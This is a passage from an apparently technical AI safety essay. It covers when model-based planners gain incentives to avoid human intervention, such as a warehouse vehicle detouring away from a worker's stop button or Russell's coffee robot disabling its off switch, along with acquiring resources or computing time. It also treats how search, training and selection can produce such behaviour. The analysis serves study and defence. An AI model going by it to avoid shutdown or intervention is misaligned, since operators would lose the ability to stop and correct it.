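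Fisac and colleagues then tested whether a longer window would have been enough by extending the half-second planner to 2 seconds and starting its search from several trajectories. These changes made it too slow for real-time use, and it still failed to overtake. Behind a driver who held a steady 24 metres per second, it kept predicting that the driver would accelerate out of the way, then braked hard. They concluded that the important difference was how the planner modelled the interaction. The 2-second planner treated the human as knowing the car's plan in advance, while the 5-second game let both drivers respond to events as they happened. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the horizon, because 2 seconds is still much shorter than 5 and the team couldn't extend the planner further.

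A planner can also overestimate its influence. When it improves a plan step by step, the effect of a small change in the car's actions on the car's reward has two parts:

$$\frac{dR_R}{du_R}=\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_R}+\frac{\partial R_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{\partial u_H^*}{\partial u_R}$$

The car's actions have a direct effect and an effect that comes through the human driver's response. Fisac and colleagues left out the second effect in their main tests. When they included it, the car that started behind the human tried to merge before it had finished overtaking, and the two cars collided. The planner had relied on the human to make room in advance, which the simulated human didn't do.

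Influence of this kind is useful under many driving costs. With the three-term cost used earlier, a car stuck behind a slower driver incurs $w_2(v-v_{\text{ref}})^2$ at every step, so for any positive weights it would benefit from the driver moving aside. Whether that benefit outweighs the cost of applying pressure depends on the weights, and there is no benefit if the car's target speed is no higher than the other driver's. Designers can also penalise such influence directly, and Fisac and colleagues suggest a cost for making other vehicles manoeuvre abruptly. Even without such a penalty, the car gains only a few seconds' use of some road space. Its movements may make another driver brake or change lanes, but they won't make the driver hand over money or passwords.

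The incentive also depends on how predictable the planner assumes people are. In the 5-second game, the probability of each human action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the action's value to the driver and β is now the planner's confidence that the driver will choose well. If moving aside is worth 2 more to the driver than staying in the lane, the predicted probability of moving aside is 88% at β = 1 and 65% at β = 0.3. In the overtaking test, the car passed the human at β = 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3, because an unpredictable driver made a collision more likely.

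## What the world model represents

The overtaking car could plan on the other driver moving aside only because its model predicted how drivers respond. A planner compares plans by their predicted cost, so it can use something as a means only if its world model connects that thing to its actions.

Suppose the warehouse vehicle's engineers had modelled only its position, speed and heading. The worker beside the aisle could still stop it, but the model would predict no stop whether or not the vehicle detoured out of the worker's reach, so the detour would only add to the cost. No cost function could give this vehicle an instrumental reason to avoid the worker.

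A model like this makes the vehicle indifferent to people, so it also has no reason to avoid hitting the worker. Workers can still affect its plans through a learned terminal value. If they often stopped the vehicle during training, places near a stop button may have acquired a high terminal cost, even though the model never predicts a stop.

### Control incentives in causal diagrams

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise test for whether an agent has a reason to influence something. The test uses a causal influence diagram, which has one node for the agent's decision, others for things in the environment, and others for utility, the quantity the agent maximises. An arrow means that one node directly affects another.

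An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U_{X_d}\mid \text{observations}\,\big]\;\neq\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\,U\mid \text{observations}\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from acting optimally. The left-hand side sets $X$ to the value it would have had under decision $d$ and keeps every other effect of the optimal decision. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence over $X$ affects its utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through $X$ to utility.

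The warehouse vehicle's model could take three forms, with cost in place of utility:

- The model leaves the worker out. The only path is plan → vehicle's route → cost.
- The model includes a fixed forecast that the worker will press the button. It adds worker presses → vehicle stops → cost, but no arrow leads from the plan to the worker.
- The model predicts that the worker can press the button only if the vehicle passes within reach. Now there is a path plan → vehicle's route → worker presses → vehicle stops → cost.

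Only the last diagram allows a control incentive on the worker's press. With the fixed forecast, the vehicle would have a lower cost if the worker didn't press, but no plan can bring that about. Everitt and colleagues call this "positive value of control" and distinguish it from a control incentive because it doesn't predict what an agent will do. An earlier version of the framework, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), used a broader "intervention incentive". *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised that definition for including events the agent could never achieve.

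Everitt and colleagues diagram the real environment. Predicting what a planner will choose requires a diagram of its world model instead, because every cost the planner compares comes from that model. Their theorems cover a single decision, so they suit a planning run that picks one fixed list of actions.

A control incentive is weaker than the instrumental incentive defined at the start, which compares whole plans. For the vehicle with $w_1=2$ and $w_2=1$, being stopped has a lower cost than the detour. If something prevented the worker's press without moving the vehicle off its line, the cost would fall to zero, so the vehicle has a control incentive on the press. But it can prevent the press only by taking the detour, so it stays on its line. Whether an incentive shown as possible in the diagram is strong enough to act on depends on the cost function.

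The diagrams also suggest how to remove an incentive. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts change the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may gain by making the user more predictable. They propose rewarding the system for predicted clicks instead, using a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. Posts can still change the user's opinions, but this no longer affects the reward. The redesign fails if the separate model already reflects the effect of earlier posts on the user.

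### Planning towards a picture

Engineers can list the variables in a model they wrote by hand. This is harder with a learned model, because its state is often an embedding, a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a camera image.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built a planner of this kind. An existing image network, which they left unchanged, turns each image into 384 numbers for each of 196 patches. A second network learns from recorded trajectories to predict the next embedding from recent embeddings and actions. The user sets a task by supplying a picture of the desired result, and the planner minimises

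$$C=\lVert \hat z_T-z_g\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat z_T$ is the embedding it predicts at the end of the plan and $z_g$ is the embedding of the goal picture. It searches with the cross-entropy method, carries out the first few actions and plans again.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) applies the same idea to real robot arms. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), its video network learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The planning version, V-JEPA 2-AC, adds a network, trained on less than 62 hours of robot video, that predicts the effect of the arm's movements. It measures the distance to the goal picture by summing absolute differences instead of squared differences.

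| | DINO-WM | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated | Real arms in two laboratories |
| Search | 100 samples, 10 rounds | 800 samples, 10 rounds |
| Planning time | 53 seconds per plan | 16 seconds per action |
| Success in simpler tasks | 98% in a maze, 92% posing an arm | 100% reaching a position |
| Success in harder tasks | 96% getting to another room, 90% pushing a T-shaped block | 65% grasping a cup, 80% moving a cup to a new place |

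The tests of V-JEPA 2-AC used only ten trials per task in each laboratory, so its percentages are rough. Both planners relied on frequent replanning. When DINO-WM executed a whole plan without replanning, its success rate fell from 98% to 80% in the maze and from 96% to 74% in the two-room task.

V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one step ahead, so people had to supply the intermediate goals. To move a cup, the arm first has to grasp it, and grasping is useful only as a means to moving it. The researchers therefore gave the planner three pictures in turn, showing the cup in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The planner worked towards these for 4, 10 and 4 steps respectively. *V-JEPA 2* lists moving an object without such pictures among the tasks that need a longer horizon.

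DINO-WM found an intermediate step, going through a door to reach the other room, although the goal picture showed only the destination. It succeeded in 82% of trials in which the wall and door were in positions absent from its training data. Going through the door is a modest example of a means that serves many goals, since it helps with every destination in the other room but none in the current one. As with value functions that take the goal as an input, a tester can count such cases by changing only the goal picture.

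### What the training data can teach

A learned model could learn that operators intervene only from data that show interventions. The robot recordings used to train V-JEPA 2-AC are poorly suited to this. Its developers cut them into 4-second clips and calculated each "action" from how far the gripper moved between frames. If someone had pressed an emergency stop, the gripper would have stayed still, and the data would show an action of zero followed by no movement. The model could not learn from such a clip that a stop prevents a commanded movement, because the data don't contain the command.

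The model may represent people better than it represents switches. Given video of someone cooking, the V-JEPA 2 network can help predict what the person will do one second later. The right action is among five guesses about 40% of the time, averaged over kinds of action, and accuracy falls for longer forecasts. So the network can represent a person reaching for something. For the planner to have a control incentive, its model would also have to predict how the arm's movements change what the person does. It could learn this only from clips in which people react to the arm.

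Some resources are also hard for a world model to learn about. V-JEPA 2-AC receives a camera image and seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening. None of these measures the power supply, and the benefit of more power would usually come long after a 4-second clip ends. Useful objects visible to the camera, such as a tool or an open door, are much easier to learn about.

Other designs could learn about shutdown more directly. Zhou and colleagues point out that many world models for reinforcement learning also predict rewards and when an episode will end, whereas DINO-WM predicts neither. If operators ended some training episodes by stopping the robot, a model that predicts endings could learn which actions lead to a stop. For a planner that loses reward when the episode ends, the model would then link decisions to shutdown and shutdown to utility, even though nobody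 had written an off switch into it.

The training data may still contain too few examples of rare events for a model to learn to predict them. V-JEPA 2-AC learned from about 23,000 trajectories, so if one in a thousand had shown a person responding to the arm, the data would have included about 23 cases. In DINO-WM's block-pushing task, a model trained on 200 trajectories succeeded 8% of the time, and one trained on 18,500 succeeded 92%. Intervention might be easier or harder to learn than pushing a block, but a handful of examples would probably not be enough for reliable predictions. Developers would remove this obstacle if they recorded thousands of interventions to make a robot respond well to people.

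### Why a longer window can make plans worse

In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues found that planners that estimate their model from data can get better results with a shorter horizon than the task's own, even when computing time is unlimited.

"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" varies the horizon through the discount rate γ used for planning and evaluates the resulting policy at the task's own rate, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so barring ties, only one policy can be optimal, whatever the model predicts. As γ approaches 1, small differences between models can make different policies optimal. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could then be optimal under some model. With so many candidates, the planner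 is more likely to choose one that looks good only because of an error in the model.

When the rewards are known and the planner has seen $n$ outcomes of each action in each state, the loss from using the estimated model is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}\;+\;\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}} .$$

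Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The left-hand term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon, which disappears as γ rises to $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The right-hand term is the loss from errors in the model. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes this second term at least 100 times larger, and collecting four times as much data halves it.

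Jiang and colleagues tested the prediction on 1,000 random problems with a true discount rate of 0.99, using between 5 and 50 short recorded trajectories. For every amount of data, the best discount rate for planning was on average well below 0.99, and it rose as the data increased.

A short window may therefore reflect a poor model rather than a decision about safety. If the model improves, engineers have a reason to lengthen the window. In the earlier example, the planner needed a window longer than 6 steps for the resource to be worth acquiring. A team that moved from 5 steps to 8 after collecting more data would create the incentive to acquire it without changing the task or the actions. Some planners might adjust the window automatically, since *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that sets the horizon for each state according to how much error the model accumulates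 around it. For such a planner, analysts have to compare the threshold with the longest horizon it can use.

### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A search tends to favour plans whose cost the model has underestimated, just as it tends to favour states whose terminal value is overestimated. Suppose 1,000 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks best will have a predicted cost of about 6.8 on average, compared with about 8.5 if there were only 10 plans. A more thorough search therefore finds larger errors as well as better plans.

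Jiang and colleagues' experiments show the same effect. As the planning discount rate rose, the chosen policies kept scoring better in the estimated model, but their real performance improved and then got worse. One defence is to keep the planner close to the model's training data. The V-JEPA 2-AC team, for example, limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because large movements were uncommon in that data.

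Errors like these can produce behaviour that resembles power-seeking. Suppose a robot arm pushes every cup to the edge of the table before starting its task, because its model wrongly predicts that cups there will slide to wherever the goal picture shows them. The arm would do this for many goals, since it uses the same faulty model to plan for all of them. Someone who counted only how often the behaviour appeared could mistake pushing cups to the edge for a convergent means.

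When the plan is carried out, a charged battery lowers later costs, while the push to the edge lowers them only in the model. That push can still be dangerous, as when Fisac and colleagues' car crashed after relying on the other driver to make room. But the remedy is a better model or a tighter limit on the search, and a planner that keeps doing badly by its own cost function isn't gaining power.

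### LeCun and Russell on the coffee robot

Yann LeCun, one of the researchers behind DINO-WM, argued in a 2019 public discussion with the computer scientist Stuart Russell that the right terms in a machine's objective can prevent dangerous instrumental goals. The discussion, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, followed an article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador arguing that intelligence doesn't by itself create a drive to dominate.

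Russell replied with a small decision problem in which the coffee robot described earlier also has a button that switches off the human. He said the robot will press the button as part of its optimal plan, however small the chance that the robot itself will be switched off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

That holds if pressing the button has no downside. If pressing it delays the coffee by one step, and the human would otherwise switch off the robot with probability $p$, then pressing is better only if the discount factor γ is greater than $1-p$. At γ = 0.99, the chance of being switched off must exceed 1%. For a receding-horizon planner, the delivery must also affect the plan's score and, most importantly, the model must include the human, the switch and the button. Russell included all three in the problem's definition, so his example proves that an instrumental incentive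 can arise without a survival instinct, but not that a given robot has that incentive.

LeCun answered that the robot's reason to preserve itself ends once it has delivered the coffee. This is right for a task that ends, but many controllers have to hold a temperature or keep a machine moving indefinitely. He also called instrumental goals much weaker than built-in ones. That difference doesn't exist in a planner's cost function, where a reduction of 40 counts the same whether it comes from driving smoothly or from avoiding a stop.

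His main answer was that only very foolish designers would omit "safeguard terms" from a powerful machine's objective, just as nobody would build a car without brakes. If a safeguard proved inadequate, people could add new terms. He also expected people to be able to attack a dangerous machine physically or build a specialised machine to defeat it. These last two answers are ways to stop a machine and don't change its incentives.

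Zador objected that attacking people would rarely be the best plan, since they might retaliate. Russell replied that it was the best plan in the problem he had defined. Both can be right, because Zador was describing a world where actions have more consequences. The planner would take these into account only if its model predicted retaliation.

LeCun and Russell disagreed more sharply over how reliably people write good objectives. LeCun cited Facebook's decision some years earlier to stop maximising clicks as an example of correcting an objective. Russell took the same case as evidence that capable engineers do give powerful systems the wrong objective. The case supports both points, since the company made the mistake and later corrected it, but it doesn't show whether people could correct a system that had an incentive to prevent the change. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated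 much of the exchange, thought LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem while Russell was not.

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner complains that neither side stated the question properly. He argues that they should have specified an environment and a set of beliefs about the agent's likely objective, then debated how probable it is that seeking power would be optimal or that the agent would learn to do it.

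### What a safeguard term requires

The warehouse vehicle shows what LeCun's safeguard would involve. Let $w_1=1$ and $w_2=3$. With the 40-step window, avoiding the worker saves 120 − 40 = 80, so a one-time penalty of more than 80 for moving out of the worker's reach removes the incentive. With an 80-step window, the vehicle would be stopped for 50 steps instead of 10, and avoiding the worker would save 600 − 80 = 520. A penalty of 100 would therefore be enough for the 40-step window but far too small for the 80-step window. A hard constraint would not require choosing a penalty size.

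Either version works only if the model predicts whether the worker can reach the button. An engineer who adds this safeguard to a model without people must therefore also add the worker. If the model also predicts that the worker may stop the vehicle, it contains the path that makes a control incentive possible. Simpler safeguards, such as a speed limit, don't have this side effect, but they don't protect the operator's ability to intervene.

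Learned embeddings make such safeguards harder to write. *V-JEPA 2* acknowledges that a planner of this kind is limited by the information in its embedding. If a working stop button and a disconnected one produce the same embedding, any penalty calculated from that embedding will be the same for both. A goal image doesn't help much either, because it shows the desired result but not what the robot must avoid on the way.

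*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed a broader design in which an agent would use a learned world model to search for actions with a low predicted cost. A built-in part of that cost, the Intrinsic Cost module, would act somewhat like pain and other innate drives in people. LeCun argued that this would make the agent "controllable and steerable" as well as capable.

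Steven Byrnes, in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts that LeCun's design might lead to controllable and even kind AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem centred on the Intrinsic Cost module. The design includes a place for safeguards but doesn't specify what engineers should put there. A plan that people would regard as exploiting a flaw in the cost function can score very well on that function.

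A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests design changes that might meet Byrnes's objections. On the problem of plans that only look brilliant, it notes that people haven't solved it among themselves either. It recommends reasoning from explicit scientific models instead of intuition, and continually bringing people and AI systems into agreement on those models. The reply calls these responses, not solutions. They might expose more bad plans before anyone carries them out, but engineers would still have to write a cost function that gives those plans a high cost.

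## Whether a sampling search finds the instrumental plan in time

A planner's cost function may favour an instrumental plan, and its world model may predict the benefit correctly, but a sampling-based planner compares only the action sequences it happens to draw. Take a robot that can avoid a shutdown only by performing six particular actions in a row, with five actions to choose from at each step. There are 5⁶ = 15,625 six-step sequences, so a uniform random sample has a 1 in 15,625 chance of being the right one. The chance that $N$ samples include it is

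$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{15{,}625}\right)^{N},$$

which is about 6% for 1,000 samples and 99.8% for 100,000. If the plan needed twelve particular actions, 100,000 samples would find it only 0.04% of the time.

These odds depend heavily on how exact the plan has to be. If two of the five actions would work at every step, 64 of the 15,625 sequences succeed, and 1,000 samples include at least one of them 98% of the time. The warehouse vehicle's detour is easy to find because many steering sequences take it a metre off its line, while entering a code on a keypad is hard to find because it requires an exact sequence.

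A planner also repeats its search. If it plans ten times a second and the opportunity lasts 10 seconds, its hundred runs of 1,000 samples test as many sequences as one run of 100,000. At the same rate, it would need 6.8 hours on average to find the twelve-step plan. A low chance of finding the plan in any one run therefore gives little protection if a machine spends months next to the same switch.

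Because the planner searches again after every action, finding the six-step plan once may not be enough. If each search draws new samples, the planner must then find the remaining five actions, then the remaining four, and so on. With 1,000 samples per search, the chances are 6%, 27%, 80% and then almost 100%, so the chance that every search succeeds is about 1.4%. A warm start keeps the rest of the previous plan as a candidate, which raises the chance of completing the plan to 6%, as long as events match the model's predictions.

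### How the search method changes the odds

The cross-entropy method refits its sampling distribution to the best sequences after each round, so its success depends on how well unfinished plans score. Suppose each round draws 1,000 sequences and keeps the best 100. If every correct action lowers the cost a little, the best 100 in the first round will average just over half of the six actions right. The planner then refits the distribution for each step separately, which gives each sample in the next round about a 2% chance of containing the whole plan. That round should include about 20 complete plans.

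The result is very different if each correct action lowers a sequence's score and only the complete plan raises it. About 262 of the first 1,000 sequences will contain none of the six actions, and unless a complete plan turns up, the best hundred will all come from this group. Refitting then gives the six actions a probability of zero. Later rounds can't find the plan unless the designer adds randomness, whereas uniform sampling would have had another 6% chance in every round. Even if the first round finds the plan, the plan is only one of the best hundred sequences, so after refitting the planner will almost never sample it again and will lose it unless it also stores its best sequence.

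Many instrumental plans have this second shape. In the earlier example, the planner took three steps to get the resource, which saved nothing until the planner had it.

*Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018) trains a policy with a similar refitting step, keeping the actions with the highest estimated values, for example the top fifth. It also suggests improving the sampled actions with a few steps of gradient ascent before ranking them. This takes more computation but may reduce the number of samples needed. Gradient steps help find an instrumental plan only if the score improves gradually on the way to it.

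Three other techniques change which sequences the planner draws. With a warm start, it can make random changes to its previous plan. With macro-actions, it chooses among fixed sequences of several actions as if each were a single action. With learned proposals, a neural network suggests which actions to try. The table gives illustrative odds for the six-step plan. The warm-start rows assume that the planner changes each action with a 20% probability, with each of the other four equally likely to replace it.

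| How the planner draws sequences | Chance per sample | Chance in 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 1 in 15,625 | 6% |
| Changes to a plan with four of the six actions right | 1 in 977 | 64% |
| Changes to a plan with none of them right | 1 in 64 million | 1 in 64,000 |
| Two three-step macro-actions in a row, from a list of five | 1 in 25 | Almost certain |
| Proposals that give each needed action 60% | 1 in 21 | Almost certain |
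| Proposals that give each needed action 2% | 1 in 16 billion | 1 in 16 million |

A warm start helps if partial progress scored well enough in an earlier run that the search already chose most of the needed actions. Otherwise, it keeps the search close to an unrelated plan. With macro-actions or learned proposals, the search can find the complete plan even when partial progress scores badly, but the necessary actions must be in the macro-action list or among those the network is likely to propose. A designer who adds a "drive to the dock" macro-action for routine charging also makes every other plan that uses the dock easier to find.

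### Weak search in *Montezuma's Revenge*

If a search never finds certain outcomes, changing their rewards can't change what it does. Turner and Tadepalli therefore treat weak search as a lack of retargetability, the property that lets someone redirect a procedure by changing its rewards. They compare two learning programs on the version of *Montezuma's Revenge* that rewards only the items the player holds at the end.

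The first program is DQN (deep Q-network), which learned to play many Atari games but scored zero on this one in published experiments. Turner and Tadepalli, who did not run DQN themselves, infer that it never picked up the first key, which is needed to leave the first room. If DQN never obtains an item, every reward function that scores only items gives it zero reward throughout training. It therefore learns the same behaviour whether a sword is worth 1 point or 1,000, and no such reward function can steer it out of the room.

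If a program could explore the next three rooms but stayed in the first, swapping the values of the key and the sword would make it leave, as in the earlier example with four items. Go-Explore, a later program that remembers how to return to places it has reached, should be even easier to redirect because it can discover more combinations of items. But Turner and Tadepalli didn't run Go-Explore either, and they say only that it is "probably" good at exploring with such rewards.

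"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" predicts that powerful planning programs will also be retargetable, provided they can reliably find high-scoring outcomes. A planner whose samples never leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge fails that condition, as DQN did.

Random shooting samples action sequences rather than outcomes, and Turner and Tadepalli note that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. For example, leaving a room might require the six-step plan and make 98 of 100 possible outcomes available. An agent that samples outcomes uniformly and keeps the best would then leave for about 98% of randomly assigned rewards, but a random-shooting planner with 1,000 samples would leave in at most about 6% of runs.

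In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli argued that reinforcement-learning agents were not yet dangerous because they couldn't learn sufficiently complex action sequences, not because their incentives were harmless. A hardware upgrade could remove the same protection from a sampling-based planner. Drawing a hundred times as many samples raises the chance of finding the six-step plan from 6% to 99.8% without changing the cost function.

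### Planners that stop before the search is finished

An anytime planner may stop before it reaches the best plan, so a theorem about the best plan doesn't directly cover it. Let $p_t$ be a decision procedure that runs for $t$ steps of computation and approaches a procedure $p$ as $t$ grows. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that, under "rather mild conditions", if $p$ favours one group of outcomes for most parameters, then $p_t$ does too after some finite time $T$.

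Their example is value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to a table of estimated values until it finds an optimal policy. If the conjecture is true, a long but finite run would tend to produce power-seeking policies in the environments their theorems cover, regardless of the random values it started from.

The result for the limit has not been proved to hold at finite times, and some conditions are clearly necessary for it to do so. At step $t$, a procedure could choose "off" with probability $1/2+1/t$ and the corridor with probability $1/2-1/t$, whatever the rewards. Its choices approach an even split, which satisfies the definition of "most", but at every finite time after the second step it favours "off".

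A proof of the conjecture wouldn't settle whether a real planner shows the tendency, because the conjecture leaves the size of $T$ unspecified. Uniform sampling would need about 169 million samples for an even chance of finding the twelve-step plan. The tendency must also exist in the result the search approaches. If a resource benefits the planner only after the window ends and the planner has no terminal value, unlimited computing time won't create an incentive to get it.

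### Proposals drawn from ordinary behaviour

A designer can deliberately limit how hard a planner searches. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed one method, the "quantilizer", in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, weighting each action by its base probability (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

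This selection can make an action at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If ordinary operators would block an off switch in one plan out of a million, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of plans will do so at most once in 10,000. The same reasoning gives Taylor's bound on harm that the utility function leaves out. The expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution with $q = 0.1$, and at most 100 times with $q = 0.01$.

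*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The choice is probably safe even though nobody has checked each apple. A maximiser would pick the rotten apple every time if its scoring ranked that apple first.

MIRI's examples of strategies that a suitable base distribution would make rare include seizing resources and handing the task to a maximiser. People often worry that agents that aim only for a good enough result will hand the task to a maximiser.

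*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes approximating a quantilizer by drawing several samples from the base distribution and returning the best one. This is random shooting with human-like proposals. Drawing $N$ samples makes any plan at most $N$ times as likely as in the base distribution, so a single sample adds no risk or ability beyond ordinary behaviour, while drawing more samples increases both.

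The cross-entropy method has no such limit. In the favourable example above, picking from the top tenth of sequences could raise the probability of the complete six-step plan at most tenfold, to about 1 in 1,562. Refitting raised it to about 1 in 45 because it combined correct actions from different sequences. A planner that starts from human driving data and refits for several rounds may therefore end up driving very differently from humans.

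A quantilizer's restraint comes from its base distribution, not from choosing randomly among good options. Turner and Tadepalli prove that a quantilizer still tends towards the larger group of outcomes if its base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. They conjecture that this also holds for other base distributions, as long as every outcome in the larger group is at least as likely as every outcome in the smaller one. Basing the distribution on data about ordinary behaviour helps when it makes power-seeking plans much rarer than other plans.

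The restraint can fail when decisions are repeated, and Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose blocking a switch takes six steps and people take each one 10% of the time, so they complete the plan once in a million attempts. A planner that quantilizes the whole plan once with $q = 0.1$ will complete it at most once in 100,000 attempts. But a planner that quantilizes each step separately, and always ranks the next step highest, can take every step with certainty. A receding-horizon planner makes a new choice every cycle, so a limit on each choice may not limit the whole sequence.

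*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* proposes one remedy, which extends quantilization to policies for a whole Markov decision process. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding such a policy, so the task is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The method is better suited to planners with a small, explicit set of states than to those that work from camera images.

Ordinary behaviour can also include the harm the designer wants to prevent. *when to use quantilization* argues that the method needs a reward function that accounts for the mistakes teachers often make themselves. If people tailgate in 10% of recorded drives, and tailgating saves time without adding a penalty to the cost function, a planner with $q = 0.1$ could tailgate on every drive. Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

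### Computing time as a resource

A sampling-based planner has no incentive to seek more computing time if every run stops after 50 milliseconds whatever the planner does, because no plan can gain it more time. Computing time can still look like a convergent means, since more of it would let the planner test more plans, which would help under almost any cost function.

A planner can have an incentive to gain more computing time only if some action can change its limit, for example by closing other programs or raising a quota, and its predictions include the benefit. Most planners' predictions leave out the benefit because their models predict the machine's surroundings but not the quality of its future searches. A standard receding-horizon planner also scores each plan as though it would carry out the whole sequence without planning again, so it assigns no value to better planning later.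 A learned terminal value could include this benefit if its inputs included the available computing time and the machine had done better in training when it had more.

Some systems do choose how long to think, and researchers call this metareasoning. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) trains language models with a reward based on the value of computation, a measure that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald introduced in 1991. For a computation $c$, it is

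$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}[\text{improvement in the decision}]-\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

The same trade-off applies to an anytime planner, which must decide when to stop searching and act. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, note that earlier methods for making this decision needed a lot of advance preparation. Their method predicts the planner's further progress while it is running.

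For example, suppose four successive 10-millisecond rounds of search reduce a plan's expected loss by 8, 4, 2 and 1, while the delay from each round adds 1.5. The controller should stop after three rounds, for a net reduction of 9.5. It has chosen to use more computing time, but it can't obtain a faster processor if its only options are to continue or stop.

A processor twice as fast would halve the cost of delay to 0.75 per round. Four rounds would then be worthwhile, and the net gain per decision would rise by 2.5 to 12. If the system predicted this increase and could buy the processor at a cost of 20, the purchase would lower its total cost once its horizon covered more than 8 later decisions. The program that could raise its own computing quota within a second would easily pass this threshold if its model predicted that a larger quota would improve its work.

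## What training and tuning add to a short-horizon planner

The checks so far treat a planner's cost function, model and search method as fixed. In practice, engineers tune the cost weights, keep the best-performing version, and retrain learned parts on logs of the machine's own operation. They often judge a version by hours or months of results. A planner whose calculations extend only 4 seconds ahead can therefore end up behaving in ways that improve results over a month.

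### How selection can favour long-run behaviour

Let θ stand for everything the engineers can change, such as cost weights and model parameters, and let Θ be the set of versions they try. They run each version for $L$ steps and keep the one with the best total on some performance metric $m$:

$$\theta^*=\arg\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} m(x_t,u_t)$$

In every version of the planner, each action $u_t$ is the first step of an $H$-step plan, but the engineers choose between versions based on results over $L$ steps, where $L$ may be thousands of times larger than $H$.

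In the earlier example, a planner with H = 5 left a resource alone because it cost 3 and saved only 1 in each of the two steps left in the window. Suppose the engineers try three versions of the cost function, which give a bonus of 0, 0.3 or 0.6 for each step spent with the resource. With the largest bonus, the two steps inside the window are worth 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, so the planner gets the resource. In a 1,000-step trial scored on the original cost, this version finishes 994 ahead of the other two, and the engineers keep it. Choosing by trial score has the same effect as applying the payoff threshold with the trial length $L$ in place of H, but only because one of the versions happened to get the resource.

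Selection can also favor planners that avoid human intervention. With a 40-step window, the warehouse vehicle stayed out of the worker's reach for half of all randomly drawn weightings. Suppose each stop lasts ten minutes in practice, because a supervisor has to restart the vehicle, and a vehicle within reach is stopped six times in an eight-hour shift. That vehicle loses an hour, so one that avoids every stop can make about 14% more deliveries. If the engineers try ten random weightings and keep the one with the most deliveries, they have a 99.9% chance of picking a vehicle that stays out of reach, provided nothing else affects deliveries as much.

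This result doesn't require a model that includes the worker. A version whose map places the aisle's centre line a metre too far from the workers would avoid the same stops and win the same trial. A test for an instrumental incentive would find none in this vehicle, because its cost function directly rewards driving along that line. The vehicle stays out of the workers' reach because the engineers selected it for deliveries, though nothing in its code connects staying out of reach with making deliveries.

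### The first experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether selection can have this effect on a learner trained only for immediate reward. They call an incentive "hidden" when the learner behaves as if it weren't there, and they describe their tests as the first published method for identifying which of a learning algorithm's incentives are hidden.

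In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its own previous choice.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains 1/2 immediately and loses 1 at the next step. An agent that discounts the next step by γ should therefore cooperate only if γ is greater than 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so the intended behaviour was to defect every time. Each agent's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. The standard learning algorithm REINFORCE adjusted that number to raise the immediate reward, and the agents almost always learned to defect.

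The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which works as follows.

1. It trains many agents in parallel for an interval of T steps.
2. It ranks them by their reward on the last step of the interval.
3. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.
4. It makes random changes to the agents' learning rates, then starts the next interval.

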